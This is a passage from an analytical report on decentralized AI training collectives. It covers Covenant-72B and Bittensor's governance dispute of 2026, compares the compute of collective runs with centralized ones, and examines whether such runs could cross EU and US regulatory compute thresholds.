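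By leaving, contributors as a group had some influence on how long the run lasted, because the team extended the schedule when turnout was low. They had no comparable influence on what the model learned. Lidin and colleagues carried out the last stage "offline", outside the live run, using 14.8 billion tokens of conversations and instructions to turn the raw model into a chatbot.

Covenant AI, which ran Subnet 3 under the name Templar, also decided how much of the reward reached the miners. According to TAO Daily's *Why is Templar (SN3) Currently Burning 95% to 100% of Miner Emissions?*, the subnet "burned" half of the miners' tokens during the 72-billion-parameter run, destroying them instead of paying them out. Once the model was finished, Covenant AI raised the share to at least 95 percent and gave the rest to the best entrant in an optimization contest. According to TAO Daily, a news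 site that covers Bittensor and strongly favors it, the team reasoned that miners should not earn anything while there was no model to train.

Some of this central control was meant to be temporary. According to Learn Bittensor, a guide to the network, model storage and parts of governance were still centralized in an earlier, smaller Templar run, and the team planned to move to community governance. Covenant AI left the network before making that move.

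### Who runs Bittensor

Covenant AI did not have complete control either, because other people could change the blockchain its subnet ran on. Subnet owners pay a fee in TAO and set the rules for their own market, but the rules of the chain itself depend on a three-member group called the triumvirate. Its members jointly hold the chain's "sudo" key, which works much like full administrator rights on a computer. Any two of them can approve an upgrade, and no one else votes on it. According to the *Bittensor Token Transparency Filing* by Blockworks, a crypto data and news company, only the triumvirate can pause the chain. Blockworks also reports that all three members are employees of the Opentensor Foundation, which has not published their names.

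Control of the computers that run the chain is also concentrated. Bittensor uses proof of authority, in which only approved machines may add new blocks of transactions, whereas Bitcoin lets anyone compete to do so. Blockworks reports that the Rao Foundation, which also develops the core software, runs these machines, while *Bittensor und TAO*, an overview on the Swiss crypto news site CVJ.CH, reports that the Opentensor Foundation controls them. Under either account, one foundation could halt the chain by switching its machines off.

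Jacob Steeves and Ala Shaabana, who founded Bittensor in 2019, left their executive roles at the Opentensor Foundation in February 2026. Blockworks lists Steeves afterwards as a core developer at the Rao Foundation, and the Opentensor Foundation's current leadership as undisclosed. By September, a press release from Bittensor Commons (2026), the non-profit that organizes the network's conference, named Etienne Leroy as a director of the Opentensor Foundation and Steeves as chief executive of another venture, Affine.

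Bittensor once had a second governing body, the senate, made up of the validators with the most stake, but it no longer existed by mid-2026. Bittensor's *Governance*, part of the network's documentation, states that there is no on-chain voting and that developers have removed the senate's code. Blockworks found the same when it looked at the software, although its own list of officeholders still includes senators. CVJ.CH was also still describing a two-chamber system after Covenant-72B had finished training.

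Learn Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026) describes a proposed replacement in which up to 20 appointed proposers would submit changes to the triumvirate. If two of its members voted in favor within seven days, the proposal would go to a review by at most 32 people, 16 of them owners of leading subnets and 16 of them large validators. The review would last a day, or up to two if many reviewers objected. A change would be canceled only if at least 51 percent voted against it, so with all 32 seats filled, 17 people would have to object within two days. If 16 objected and the other 16 didn't vote, the change would go through.

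This would be a real but weak check. The triumvirate would still be well protected, because replacing one of its members would require a decision under the same procedure, and the triumvirate could reject that decision at the first stage. The review also has no effect while its seats are empty.

None of this had taken effect by August 3, 2026, when Learn Bittensor last updated its page. The target dates have also slipped. TAO Daily reported in *Recap of Bittensor's Novelty Search* that Steeves expected decentralized governance before the end of 2026. In *Const Unveils Bittensor's Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet* (Const is Steeves's online name), it reported that a first version was already complete and would arrive over the summer. But on June 11, Taostats' *Governance* (2026) described the code as unfinished and not yet on even a development network. Steeves published another roadmap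 that month, which Blockworks says targets full decentralization around December 2027.

The triumvirate's power over the chain did not change during the year, but some of the rules it administers changed, mostly after the quarrel with Covenant AI.

### The dispute of April 2026

Covenant AI announced on April 9 that it was leaving Bittensor. It had just completed the network's most celebrated project, which had raised the total value of Subnet 3's tokens from $20 million to $100 million, according to *Breaking of the Covenant* in TAO Times, a newsletter sympathetic to Bittensor. In a public statement, Dare called Bittensor's promise that no single entity controlled it "a lie" and its governance "decentralization theatre". The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reported that he accused Steeves of controlling the triumvirate, making changes whenever he liked, and punishing Covenant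 AI for growing too big to manage.

Steeves replied the next day, and The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reports his answers. Emissions are the new tokens that the protocol creates and distributes.

| Dare's allegation | Steeves's answer |
|---|---|
| He suspended emissions to Covenant AI's subnets | He has no power to do this; he sold some of his tokens in the subnets, which affects emissions as any sale does |
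| He stopped the team from moderating its own chat channels | He kept Dare from deleting critical posts for a while, then restored the ability, and never removed him as moderator |
| He deprecated the team's subnet infrastructure on his own authority | He did not know what this referred to |
| He sold tokens in large, visible amounts to apply pressure | He sold less than 1 percent of what he had invested in Dare's teams |
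| He has effective control of the triumvirate | No answer |

Dare's statement caused the price of TAO to fall from $338 to $285 within two hours. The next day it was around $262, a loss of more than a fifth for holders. Some users on X blamed Covenant AI for leaving without warning its own community.

The accounts of the emissions differ less than they seem to. Until an upgrade in mid-2026, a subnet's share of new TAO depended on how much TAO had recently flowed into and out of it. Anyone could reduce that share without special access by selling the subnet's tokens, which took TAO out. An investor as large as Steeves could therefore hurt a subnet just by selling, though the effect would have been slight if his sales were as small as he claimed. He said he sold because the three subnets were not running and were burning nearly all their rewards. TAO Daily's earlier report supports the claim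 about burning, at least for Subnet 3, and shows that Covenant AI had chosen to do it. But Subnet 3 was not entirely idle, because the optimization contest was going on.

Unchained's *Covenant AI Calls Bittensor Decentralization Theatre, Exits Network as TAO Falls 15%* repeated Dare's claim that the loss of emissions had cut off the team's income. BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor* cautioned at the time that nobody had independently confirmed any of the allegations.

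Steeves thought he was protecting honest criticism, and he may have been right, but his answer about the chat channels was in effect an admission that he could overrule a subnet owner in that owner's own channel. This is little evidence of who controls the blockchain, where the power to make changes depends on the sudo key.

The claim that Steeves controls the triumvirate remains unproven. It is plausible because he led the foundation that employs its members until two months before the dispute, but he may not have kept control over them after leaving. Outsiders cannot check who holds the three keys because the foundation keeps the names private. It is well established that any two of three unnamed employees of one foundation can change the rules for every subnet without a vote. This supports Dare's general point about Bittensor's governance, whether or not he was right about Steeves.

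Steeves said in April that he could not suspend a subnet's emissions, but by the summer, rule changes had also given the triumvirate an acknowledged way to cut them. TAO Daily explained in *TaoFlow Is Gone as Bittensor Ships Its Biggest Emission Mechanism Overhaul Yet* that under the new formula, a subnet that burns more of its miners' rewards receives fewer emissions, and that either a validator or the triumvirate can impose such a burn on a subnet that fakes its work.

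### Subnet 3 after Covenant AI

On the evening of the exit, Steeves predicted that it would produce the first Bittensor subnets to "run headless", meaning without an owner in charge. TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking* (2026) reported that within four days he had rebuilt Subnet 3 himself under the name Teutonic. He said he had written Templar's original mechanism and that it was too limited because it forced all miners to use the same hardware. The paper on the Gauntlet does list him as an author.

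Teutonic's miners compete to improve a model instead of combining their updates. Validators test each challenger on 10,000 samples of text. The miner whose model has the lowest loss becomes "king" and collects all the subnet's miner rewards until somebody beats it, much as in the old contest on Subnet 9. Steeves started the contest on April 13 with a 0.9-billion-parameter model and spoke of eventually reaching a trillion. TAO Daily later reported in *Teutonic (SN3) Is Cooking a 24B Looped Transformer* that he had moved on to a 24-billion-parameter design that uses the same layers several times.

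Dare still held the owner key to Subnet 3. A subnet's scoring software runs on the validators' machines, which is presumably how Steeves could replace the mechanism without that key. But Steeves warned people not to buy the subnet's token, because Dare could still drain the money from its pool. TAO Daily described the matter as unresolved when it reported on the 24-billion-parameter model. In covering the exit, the site first accused Covenant AI of having "dumped $10 million on the community" but later credited it with leaving roughly $10 million for the community. Neither article showed the transactions.

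Steeves's longer-term answer was a rule called conviction, which ties ownership of a subnet to locked tokens. People lock up tokens in support of the owner or a rival, and investors can see in advance when an owner is preparing to sell. A takeover becomes possible in a subnet more than a year old once a challenger reaches 10 percent conviction. TAO Daily reported that allowing takeovers would need a separate sudo transaction, so token holders' power to replace an owner depended on the triumvirate's consent. Bittensor (2026) lists conviction-based ownership as a feature of version 431 of its software, released in July.

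Subnet 3 continued to operate. Bittensor Subnet 47, which pays miners to improve finished models, plans to start its next phase from a checkpoint from "Teutonic.ai Subnet 3". Covenant AI's later history is less clear. Dare said that the team would continue its decentralized training work outside Bittensor and announce new projects soon. OpenAgents claimed in *OAPN #3* that some people connected to Templar had joined it, and that it was preparing a distributed training run on its own network, Pylon. OpenAgents had an interest in advertising such moves and did not say how many people had joined.

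### Projects that claim to have no operator

Kryś and colleagues found no fully decentralized training protocol in mid-2025. Several newer projects describe themselves as if they had built one.

The boldest claim comes from VRAM AI, which in May 2026 advertised a training network with "No operator, no whitelist, no trusted coordinator". Its design addresses a weakness of the Gauntlet, which requires trust in the validator that does the scoring. VRAM's validators calculate scores inside a sealed section of an Amazon server, which signs each result, and a contract on the Sui blockchain checks the signature before it pays anyone. A validator therefore cannot simply invent a score. But somebody still has to choose the model and the training text, and the network relies on Amazon's hardware. The announcement also names a company, VRAM AI Limited, and a $10 million funding agreement. At the time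 of the announcement, VRAM AI had tested the system on a small language model but had not launched its main network.

BlockTrain, the Spheroid Labs design that trains blocks of a model independently, offers even less evidence on this point. Toth and Oprisa call the protocol decentralized, but in their shared training run all six workers were on a single server with eight GPUs. That run can show whether the method learns, but not whether the workers could operate without Spheroid Labs.

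Teutonic gives contributors more freedom than Covenant-72B did. Miners choose their own text, hardware and training methods, and are judged only on the result. Steeves still picked the starting model, designed the contest and announced the move to a larger model. Whoever sets the test also influences what miners train for, because a model that does well on the test's 10,000 samples wins even if it is poor at everything else.

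Covenant AI started and steered Covenant-72B. The power to stop it was more widely shared, because the triumvirate could have paused the blockchain and the leading validator could have stopped selecting updates. A run can still have an operator when several parties are able to stop it, just as a factory still has an owner when the electricity company can cut off its power. The people who exercised practical control over the run are known by name, though the legal consequences depend on more than that control.

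The events on Subnet 3 suggest the same conclusion, although the evidence is limited because the 72-billion-parameter run had finished before Covenant AI left. The blockchain, the validators and the token market survived the departure, but Covenant AI's training program did not continue on the subnet. It was replaced by a different contest to train a different model, with a new person directing it.

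A run with no operator would need settings that were fixed at launch or that contributors changed by vote. Covenant AI's team changed its run's settings twice, both times because training was falling short of the plan. A collective with fixed settings would have to get them all right in advance, and one that used votes would have to hold them quickly, among contributors who may leave before the run ends and who earn tokens whether or not the finished model is any good.

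## How large the runs have been

Covenant-72B, at about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, is probably the largest training run a collective has completed. It used about eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 did at the end of 2024. The table lists the main pretraining runs (those that started from random parameters), with compute calculated by the 6ND formula.

| Run | Date | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Contributors | Whitelisted? |
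|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Late 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14 machines | Yes |
| Consilience | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Unknown | Yes |
| Node0-7.5B | September 2025 | 7.5 billion | 36.6 billion | 1.6 × 10²¹ | Over 1,700 GPUs | No |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | At least 70 peers in all, 16.9 per round on average | No |
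| Pluralis-8B | May 2026 | 8.6 billion | 532 billion | 2.7 × 10²² | 330 machines, plus Pluralis's own | No |
| Orion-100B | Mid-2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | 48 rented GPUs | Closed to outsiders |
| Pluralis-13B | September 2026 | 13 billion | 62.4 billion | 4.9 × 10²¹ | Unknown | No |

The token counts are approximate. Those for INTELLECT-1, Consilience and Covenant-72B come from Lidin and colleagues, and those for Node0 and the two later Pluralis models come from Pluralis' *What is Agora?*. Covenant-72B took 6,190 rounds. With 16.9 peers per round and 11.8 million tokens per peer, that gives 1.23 trillion tokens, slightly more than the reported 1.1 trillion.

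The size of the Consilience run is less certain. Epoch AI put the largest runs of 2025 between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, and the top of that range is twice the formula's estimate for Consilience. Lidin and colleagues say Consilience was still in training when they tested it, so Nous Research may have trained it on more text than the 1.2 trillion tokens they list. In that case, the run could have been as large as Covenant-72B's or larger.

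### Counting parameters and counting compute

0G Labs (2026), a company that builds a blockchain for AI, claims the record. In a March press release, it cited DiLoCoX-107B, a 107-billion-parameter model that it trained in July 2025 using technology developed with the phone company China Mobile. 0G Labs bases its claim on the parameter count, which is 48 percent higher than Covenant-72B's, but compute depends just as much on the number of tokens. The company also said it had started training the model again in public and would release the weights, checkpoints and benchmark results, which would make the claim easier to check.

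Orion-100B shows that parameter counts can mislead about the size of a training run. In *Orion-100B*, Steffen Cruz calls it the largest pretraining run over the open internet that his team knows of. His company, Macrocosmos, develops IOTA, the project on Bittensor's Subnet 9 that divides a model among many machines. Macrocosmos split the 100-billion-parameter model into 16 pieces and kept three copies of each, with every copy on a single Nvidia A100 GPU. The 48 GPUs were in five data centers in the United States. Training ran at about 65 percent of the speed the same GPUs would have reached side by side in one building.

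Macrocosmos stopped the run after about two days because of the cost. By then the model had processed 1.1 billion tokens, a thousandth of Covenant-72B's 1.1 trillion. At Orion's average of 9,000 tokens per second, matching that total would have taken almost four years. Cruz presents the run as a test of whether the system works. The run is good evidence that it does, but it is not evidence that anyone can yet train a useful model of that size this way.

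### How much the contributors supplied

Covenant-72B's training run averaged 16.9 peers per round. Most peers had eight B200 GPUs and a few had larger machines, so the run used about 135 GPUs at a time, or somewhat more. Meta used more than 100 times as many to train Llama 3 405B.

Epoch AI estimated in December 2025, partway through the run, that Covenant AI's network was achieving 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about 1/300 the speed of the largest AI data centers. The average over the finished run appears to be much lower. The run used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, and if its 6,190 rounds of about 21 minutes followed one another without a break, it took 91 days and averaged about 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. The largest data centers were about 5,000 times faster than this average. Epoch AI's estimate may be closer to the GPUs' theoretical capacity.

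The run with the most hardware contributors was one of the smallest. Pluralis trained Node0-7.5B on more than 1,700 consumer GPUs around the world, but the run used only 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP. INTELLECT-1 used about 36 times as much compute on at most 14 machines. The largest runs so far have depended on a small number of people with expensive servers rather than on wide participation.

Counting machines can also exaggerate outsiders' role. At one point during the Pluralis-8B run, the public dashboard linked in Avraham and colleagues' report showed Pluralis supplying 92 percent of the pooled computing power and contributors 8 percent. The dashboard had no benchmark results yet, so this was probably early in the run, and the outsiders' share may have grown.

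The pool had a capacity of about 28,000 trillion FLOP per second at that moment, of which Pluralis supplied about 26,000. The average speed and efficiency that Avraham and colleagues report for the whole run imply an average pool of about 40,000. If Pluralis kept its machines running and outsiders supplied the rest, a rough estimate is that outsiders contributed a third of the average capacity. Pluralis-8B showed that strangers' graphics cards can help train a model of this size, but the company probably did most of the computing itself.

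### How good the models are

Lidin and colleagues used the same software to test Covenant-72B and other models. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three of their seven benchmarks, along with training compute calculated with the 6ND formula. MMLU consists of exam questions from many subjects, and ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions. In HellaSwag, the model has to pick the sensible continuation of a short description.

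| Model | Training | Compute (FLOP) | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | Collective | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1 | 56.8 | 80.6 |
| Consilience | Collective | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2 | 31.1 | 63.7 |
| INTELLECT-1 | Collective | 6 × 10²² | 32.7 | 44.8 | 70.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | One company | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6 | 57.4 | 84.3 |
| LLM360 K2 | One cluster | 5.5 × 10²³ | 65.5 | 53.8 | 82.9 |
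| Llama 2 7B | One company | 8.4 × 10²² | 41.7 | 45.1 | 76.2 |

Covenant-72B is far better than the earlier collective models and about as good as centralized models of its size. It used less compute than Llama 2 70B or K2, so training over the internet does not seem to have reduced its quality much.

Its small lead on MMLU, however, came from the final training phase, which used higher-quality material and a little over 1 percent of the training tokens. Before this phase, the model scored 62.5 and was behind both. Its HellaSwag score fell slightly during the phase, from 81.4 to 80.6. Lidin and colleagues attribute the remaining differences mainly to data and training recipes, and these probably also explain the scores on which their model is ahead.

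MMLU questions have four possible answers, so guessing gets about 25 percent right. Consilience scored 24.2 percent, no better than guessing, although it used almost five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1. Its HellaSwag score shows that it had learned something about language. Consilience trained partly on computer code and web text in many languages, which may have lowered its scores on English exams, and it was a checkpoint from an unfinished project. The comparison doesn't show whether the training method also lowered its scores.

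The centralized models in this comparison are old, with Llama 2 dating from 2023 and K2 from 2024. Covenant-72B could read at most 2,048 tokens at once, roughly 1,500 words, until the team extended the limit to about 8,000 tokens while turning the model into a chatbot. The chatbot solved 26.3 percent of the problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, compared with 19.1 percent for K2's chat version and 10.7 percent for Llama 2's. On GSM8K, which has simpler word problems, it scored 63.9 percent, below K2's 79.0 percent.

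*ImportAI 449* (2026), an issue of Jack Clark's newsletter, described Covenant-72B as a model people would have been pleased with in 2023 or 2024 but "a bit old fashioned in 2026". That seems fair, and INTELLECT-1 was further behind. Epoch AI estimated that INTELLECT-1 would score about 98 on its general capability index, the same level as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model from about the same time with less than a sixth as many parameters.

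### Growth before and after March 2026

Epoch AI found that the compute of decentralized training projects had increased 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while compute for the leading companies' models was growing about fivefold a year. The largest decentralized runs of 2025 still used about 1,000 times less compute than a model like xAI's Grok 4. Epoch AI calculated that catching up would take five and a half years if both growth rates held. Covenant-72B used about 1.7 times as much compute as the 6ND estimate for Consilience, so it did little to close the gap.

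Growth has recently been slower than Epoch AI's rate of 20 times a year. From INTELLECT-1 in December 2024 to Covenant-72B in March 2026, the compute used in the largest run rose eightfold, a rate of about 5 times a year, which is no faster than at the leading companies. At Epoch AI's rate, a collective would have finished a run of about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP by then. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, and one large project could change it. But much of the rapid growth probably came from the early years, when runs were so small that a single funded project could multiply the record many times.

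Since March 2026, no known collective run has used nearly as much compute as Covenant-72B. Pluralis-8B used about an eighteenth as much, Pluralis-13B about a hundredth and Orion-100B less than a seven-hundredth.

The technology hasn't necessarily stalled. Pluralis increased its compute almost 17-fold between Node0 in September 2025 and Pluralis-8B in May 2026. The 13-billion-parameter run in September 2026 used less compute because Pluralis designed it to test new software that lets contributors' machines pass intermediate results directly to each other instead of through central trainer programs. Avraham and colleagues report that Pluralis-8B got 63 percent as much training out of each unit of computing power as a cluster of H100 GPUs would have.

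Macrocosmos made a similar choice. Cruz writes that IOTA launched in June 2025 with a 15-billion-parameter run that anyone could join, and that the run collapsed almost immediately under overload and attacks. From August 2025 to April 2026, the team ran more than 700 experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Together these processed almost 15 trillion tokens, or about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP by the formula, twice as much as INTELLECT-1. Macrocosmos therefore had access to far more compute than Orion used, but spread it over hundreds of small models. It plans to open later Orion runs to untrusted contributors and eventually to home computers.

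Nous Research has also used Psyche for post-training, the stage that adapts a pretrained model to its intended use. *Introducing Hermes 4.3* presents the company's first production model post-trained entirely on the network. The machines were in data centers and communicated over the open internet, and Nous Research trained a second version conventionally for comparison. Post-training usually takes far less compute than pretraining. For Covenant-72B, it used little more than 1 percent as many tokens. Hermes 4.3 is evidence that Psyche can do commercially useful work, but it adds little to the growth in compute.

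### INTELLECT-3 and the return to one cluster

Prime Intellect changed direction more clearly than the others by training INTELLECT-3, released in late 2025, on a single cluster of 512 Nvidia H200 GPUs in 64 machines. The company writes that it isolated slow or faulty machines before training by testing InfiniBand, the fast cabling that connects them. It could do this because it controlled the whole cluster.

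INTELLECT-3 also built on an existing model instead of pretraining a new one. The *INTELLECT 3 Technical Report* describes fine-tuning GLM-4.5-Air, a finished base model, on examples and then training it with large-scale reinforcement learning. Prime Intellect had already done reinforcement learning over the internet for INTELLECT-2, so slow connections don't explain its return to a cluster very well. A more likely reason is that one cluster is easier to manage, especially when the model's programs have to run in hundreds of isolated test environments on each machine. Epoch AI still saw INTELLECT-3 as preparation for larger decentralized runs of this type.

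Prime Intellect's business has since moved further toward hardware it manages itself. Its blog posts from mid-May to early June 2026 cover hosted evaluations, research on AI agents and a partnership with Nvidia on the Nemotron models. Sacra's *prime intellect*, an investor research profile, reports that by October customers could retrain all of a model's weights on GPUs that Prime Intellect manages. The company, which made pooled training well known, now earns money from this service and is plainly its operator.

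### Marin, an open run with a named operator

The largest fully public training run of 2026 came from Marin, a project outside the collectives. Marin began at Stanford University in 2024 to develop language models in the open, and now belongs to Open Athena, a non-profit that employs all of Marin's full-time engineers. The model has 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active for any one token, and Open Athena planned to train it on 18 trillion tokens (*Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched*, 2026). Counting only active parameters, the formula gives about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the planned run, five times as much as Covenant-72B.

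A foundation set up by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife, Lori, donated the computing time. The GPUs were at CoreWeave, a cloud company, and outsiders could not add their own. In every other respect, the project was more open than most collectives. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) reports that the team documented the architecture, the data and the expected loss on GitHub, and that anyone could follow the run on a live dashboard. The team also predicted the model's score on a standard benchmark from runs 300 times smaller.

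Dial (2026) reports in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* that the model finished pretraining on November 5, almost four weeks before the planned date of December 1. The team had 768 Nvidia GB200 chips and a fixed deadline, and each week it asked whether another week of tuning would produce a better model than starting immediately. During the run, the team adjusted the mix of training data and twice increased the length of text the model could read at once, from 4,000 to 16,000 and then 65,000 tokens.

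Marin trained an earlier model with 32 billion parameters under conditions closer to those in a collective, using spare Google chips that Google could take back at any time. Hall recalls that one full-time employee could not keep such a run under control, particularly once the loss began to spike, and the team eventually moved to a stable block of chips to finish it. By the time of the 535-billion-parameter run, Marin had ten full-time staff and software that recovered from hardware failures automatically, and Hall describes that run as "almost boringly" smooth.

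Covenant AI and Marin both adjusted their runs midway and let the public watch. For Marin, it is clear who made the decisions. According to Hall's launch note, Larry Dial led the work on the model and training recipe, and Will Held was responsible for much of the data and evaluation. Open Athena employs the full-time team. An authority that wanted to ask about the run or have it stopped would know whom to contact.

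## Whether a collective could cross a regulatory compute threshold

Collectives have already crossed the lowest compute threshold that European regulators use. Training Covenant-72B and Consilience took more than 10²³ FLOP each, the amount above which the European Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose. The thresholds that bring safety duties are much higher. Covenant-72B would have needed about 21 times as much compute to reach the 10²⁵ FLOP at which EU law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk, and about 210 times as much to reach the 10²⁶ FLOP in the laws of California and New York.

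### The thresholds

The 10²⁵ figure is in the EU's AI Act, but 10²³ comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which are not binding but set out how the Commission intends to enforce the act. To count as general-purpose, a model must also be able to generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission chose 10²³ as a typical amount of compute for training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data.

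A small model can exceed the compute threshold while a larger one stays below it, if the small model is trained on many more tokens. One of the Commission's examples, a model with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens, took 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. INTELLECT-1 had almost 17 times as many parameters but was trained on only 1 trillion tokens, and it stayed below the threshold at 6 × 10²² FLOP.

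The 10²³ criterion is only indicative, so a model that exceeds it but cannot competently do a wide range of tasks is not general-purpose. Nous Research could argue this about Consilience, which did no better than guessing on the MMLU exam questions. The argument would probably fail, since the Commission reserves the exception for unusual cases, and its examples are models built for one job, such as transcribing speech.

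The EU calls whoever develops a model and puts it on the market a provider. Providers of models trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP have fairly light duties, mainly documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Above 10²⁵, a provider must also evaluate the model for dangerous behavior, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross this threshold, which can be before training ends. The provider can argue that its model is not among the most advanced and therefore poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are comparable to those of models above the threshold.

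The American laws set their threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained on broad data that can do many different tasks, according to the law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). It has a separate category for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. None of the companies behind the collectives is likely to be near that figure. New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute threshold for models developed, deployed or operated in the state, and takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

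The strictest compute thresholds are in a proposal that no government has adopted. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, call for a coalition led by the United States and China to ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which considers advanced AI an extinction risk, and they set the limits low because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. Four collective runs so far would have needed approval: INTELLECT-1, Consilience, Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B. The ban would not have stopped any of them, but it would stop a run using a little more than twice the compute of Covenant-72B.

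The same proposal prohibits anyone from keeping more computing power outside a monitored facility than 16 Nvidia H100 GPUs provide. Nvidia rates a B200 at a little over twice the computing power of an H100, so an ordinary Covenant-72B peer, with eight B200s, would have slightly exceeded this limit.

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | What happens above it | Covenant-72B, at 4.8 × 10²³ |
|---|---|---|---|
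| MIRI treaty proposal | 10²² | Authorities must approve and monitor the run | 48 times above |
| EU guidelines | 10²³ | The Commission normally treats the model as general-purpose | 4.8 times above |
| MIRI treaty proposal | 10²⁴ | Ban | 2.1 times short |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | The law presumes systemic risk | 21 times short |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Transparency and incident reporting | 210 times short |
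| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Transparency and incident reporting | 210 times short |

### What a collective would have to count

The Commission lets providers estimate compute either with the 6ND formula or by multiplying the number of GPUs by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. Either method is acceptable if the provider believes the result is accurate to within 30 percent. Both are easy for a company with its own cluster. The organizers of a collective know the size of the model, but they may know little about the contributors' hardware or how much text each one processed.

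The reported token count for Covenant-72B differs by only about 12 percent from the count implied by the number of rounds and peers, so there was little uncertainty about how much text it was trained on. Turnout was erratic, but the total was still foreseeable because Covenant AI extended the schedule to meet its token target. Compute would be much harder to measure in the contest that replaced Covenant AI's program on Subnet 3. Its miners submit only finished models, and each winner becomes the starting point for the next challengers, so the total compute may keep growing without anyone being able to add it up.

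**Rejected work.** The count also depends on whether it includes rejected work. Covenant-72B's total of 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP covers only the updates used in the model, which came from 16.9 of the 24.4 peers active in an average round. If every active peer did a full round of training, the total was 44 percent higher, or about 6.9 × 10²³ FLOP. That is an upper estimate, since some rejected peers may have copied their updates or trained on less text.

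For the 10²³ threshold, the Commission counts only compute that contributes directly to changes in the parameters, which excludes rejected updates. For the 10²⁵ systemic-risk threshold, providers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 pieces of private training text and keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts, because finding the best 10 required generating all of them. The same reasoning could apply to a validator that chooses the best 20 updates from a larger pool. But the Commission also lets providers leave out failed experiments whose results they discard, and it does not mention rejected updates. A run with 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP of accepted work and Covenant-72B's rejection rate would be just above the systemic-risk threshold if rejected updates count, and well below it otherwise.

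In reinforcement learning, generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, and training on it takes about 6. Suppose a collective has a 32-billion-parameter model generate 1 trillion tokens of attempted answers and trains it on half of them. Generation takes 6.4 × 10²² FLOP and training takes 9.6 × 10²², for a total of 1.6 × 10²³. The total exceeds 10²³ FLOP only if generation is counted.

This matters because outsiders' machines generate most of the text. In INTELLECT-2, they did 4.5 times as much computing as Prime Intellect's own cluster, so an estimate based on that cluster alone would have missed more than four-fifths of the work. According to Epoch AI, the project also discarded whole groups of attempts when comparing them gave the model nothing to learn from. The computing behind these attempts would count toward the 10²⁵ threshold if the text stayed private. If the collective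 published the text, it might not have to count the computing used to generate it, because the Commission exempts the generation of publicly available synthetic data. The exemption exists because developers often cannot tell synthetic text from other public text, but that hardly applies to a group that generated the text itself.

Collectives can also save most of the compute by starting from a finished model, as INTELLECT-2 did with QwQ-32B. Under the Commission's rules, a provider's cumulative total includes the compute used to produce any existing parameters it builds on. But a developer who modifies another company's model normally becomes the provider of the new version only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

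A third of a strong model's training compute is a lot for a collective. Scher and colleagues estimate that the open model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a modification would have to use more than 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost three times the compute of Covenant-72B. A collective could therefore modify a model much stronger than any it could train from scratch and still not count as a provider under the EU's rules. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the criterion and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

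California's 10²⁶ figure includes compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Read literally, this rule could make a collective's model a frontier model because of compute that another developer used to train it. New York's law does not cover companies that only use, license or host other developers' models or build applications on them, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That exception doesn't clearly cover a group that extensively retrains another developer's model.

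### How many peers a larger run would need

Covenant-72B's settings show how much one peer can contribute. In each round, a peer trained for 30 steps on 192 passages of 2,048 tokens:

192 × 2,048 × 30 ≈ 11.8 million tokens

6 × 72.7 billion parameters × 11.8 million tokens ≈ 5.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

A round took 20 minutes of training and 70 seconds of communication, so a peer averaged about 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second over the full 1,270 seconds. Reaching 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days requires an average of 1.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, or about 290 such peers. The table also shows how long Covenant-72B would have taken at its actual average speed.

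| Target (FLOP) | Peers needed for 100 days | B200 GPUs | Time at Covenant-72B's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 29 | 230 | 6 months |
| 10²⁵ | 290 | 2,300 | 5 years |
| 10²⁶ | 2,900 | 23,000 | 50 years |

The first row requires only slightly more peers than the 24.4 active in a typical round of Covenant-72B. A collective could probably exceed the proposed treaty's limit with its existing method and participants, if it used all of them.

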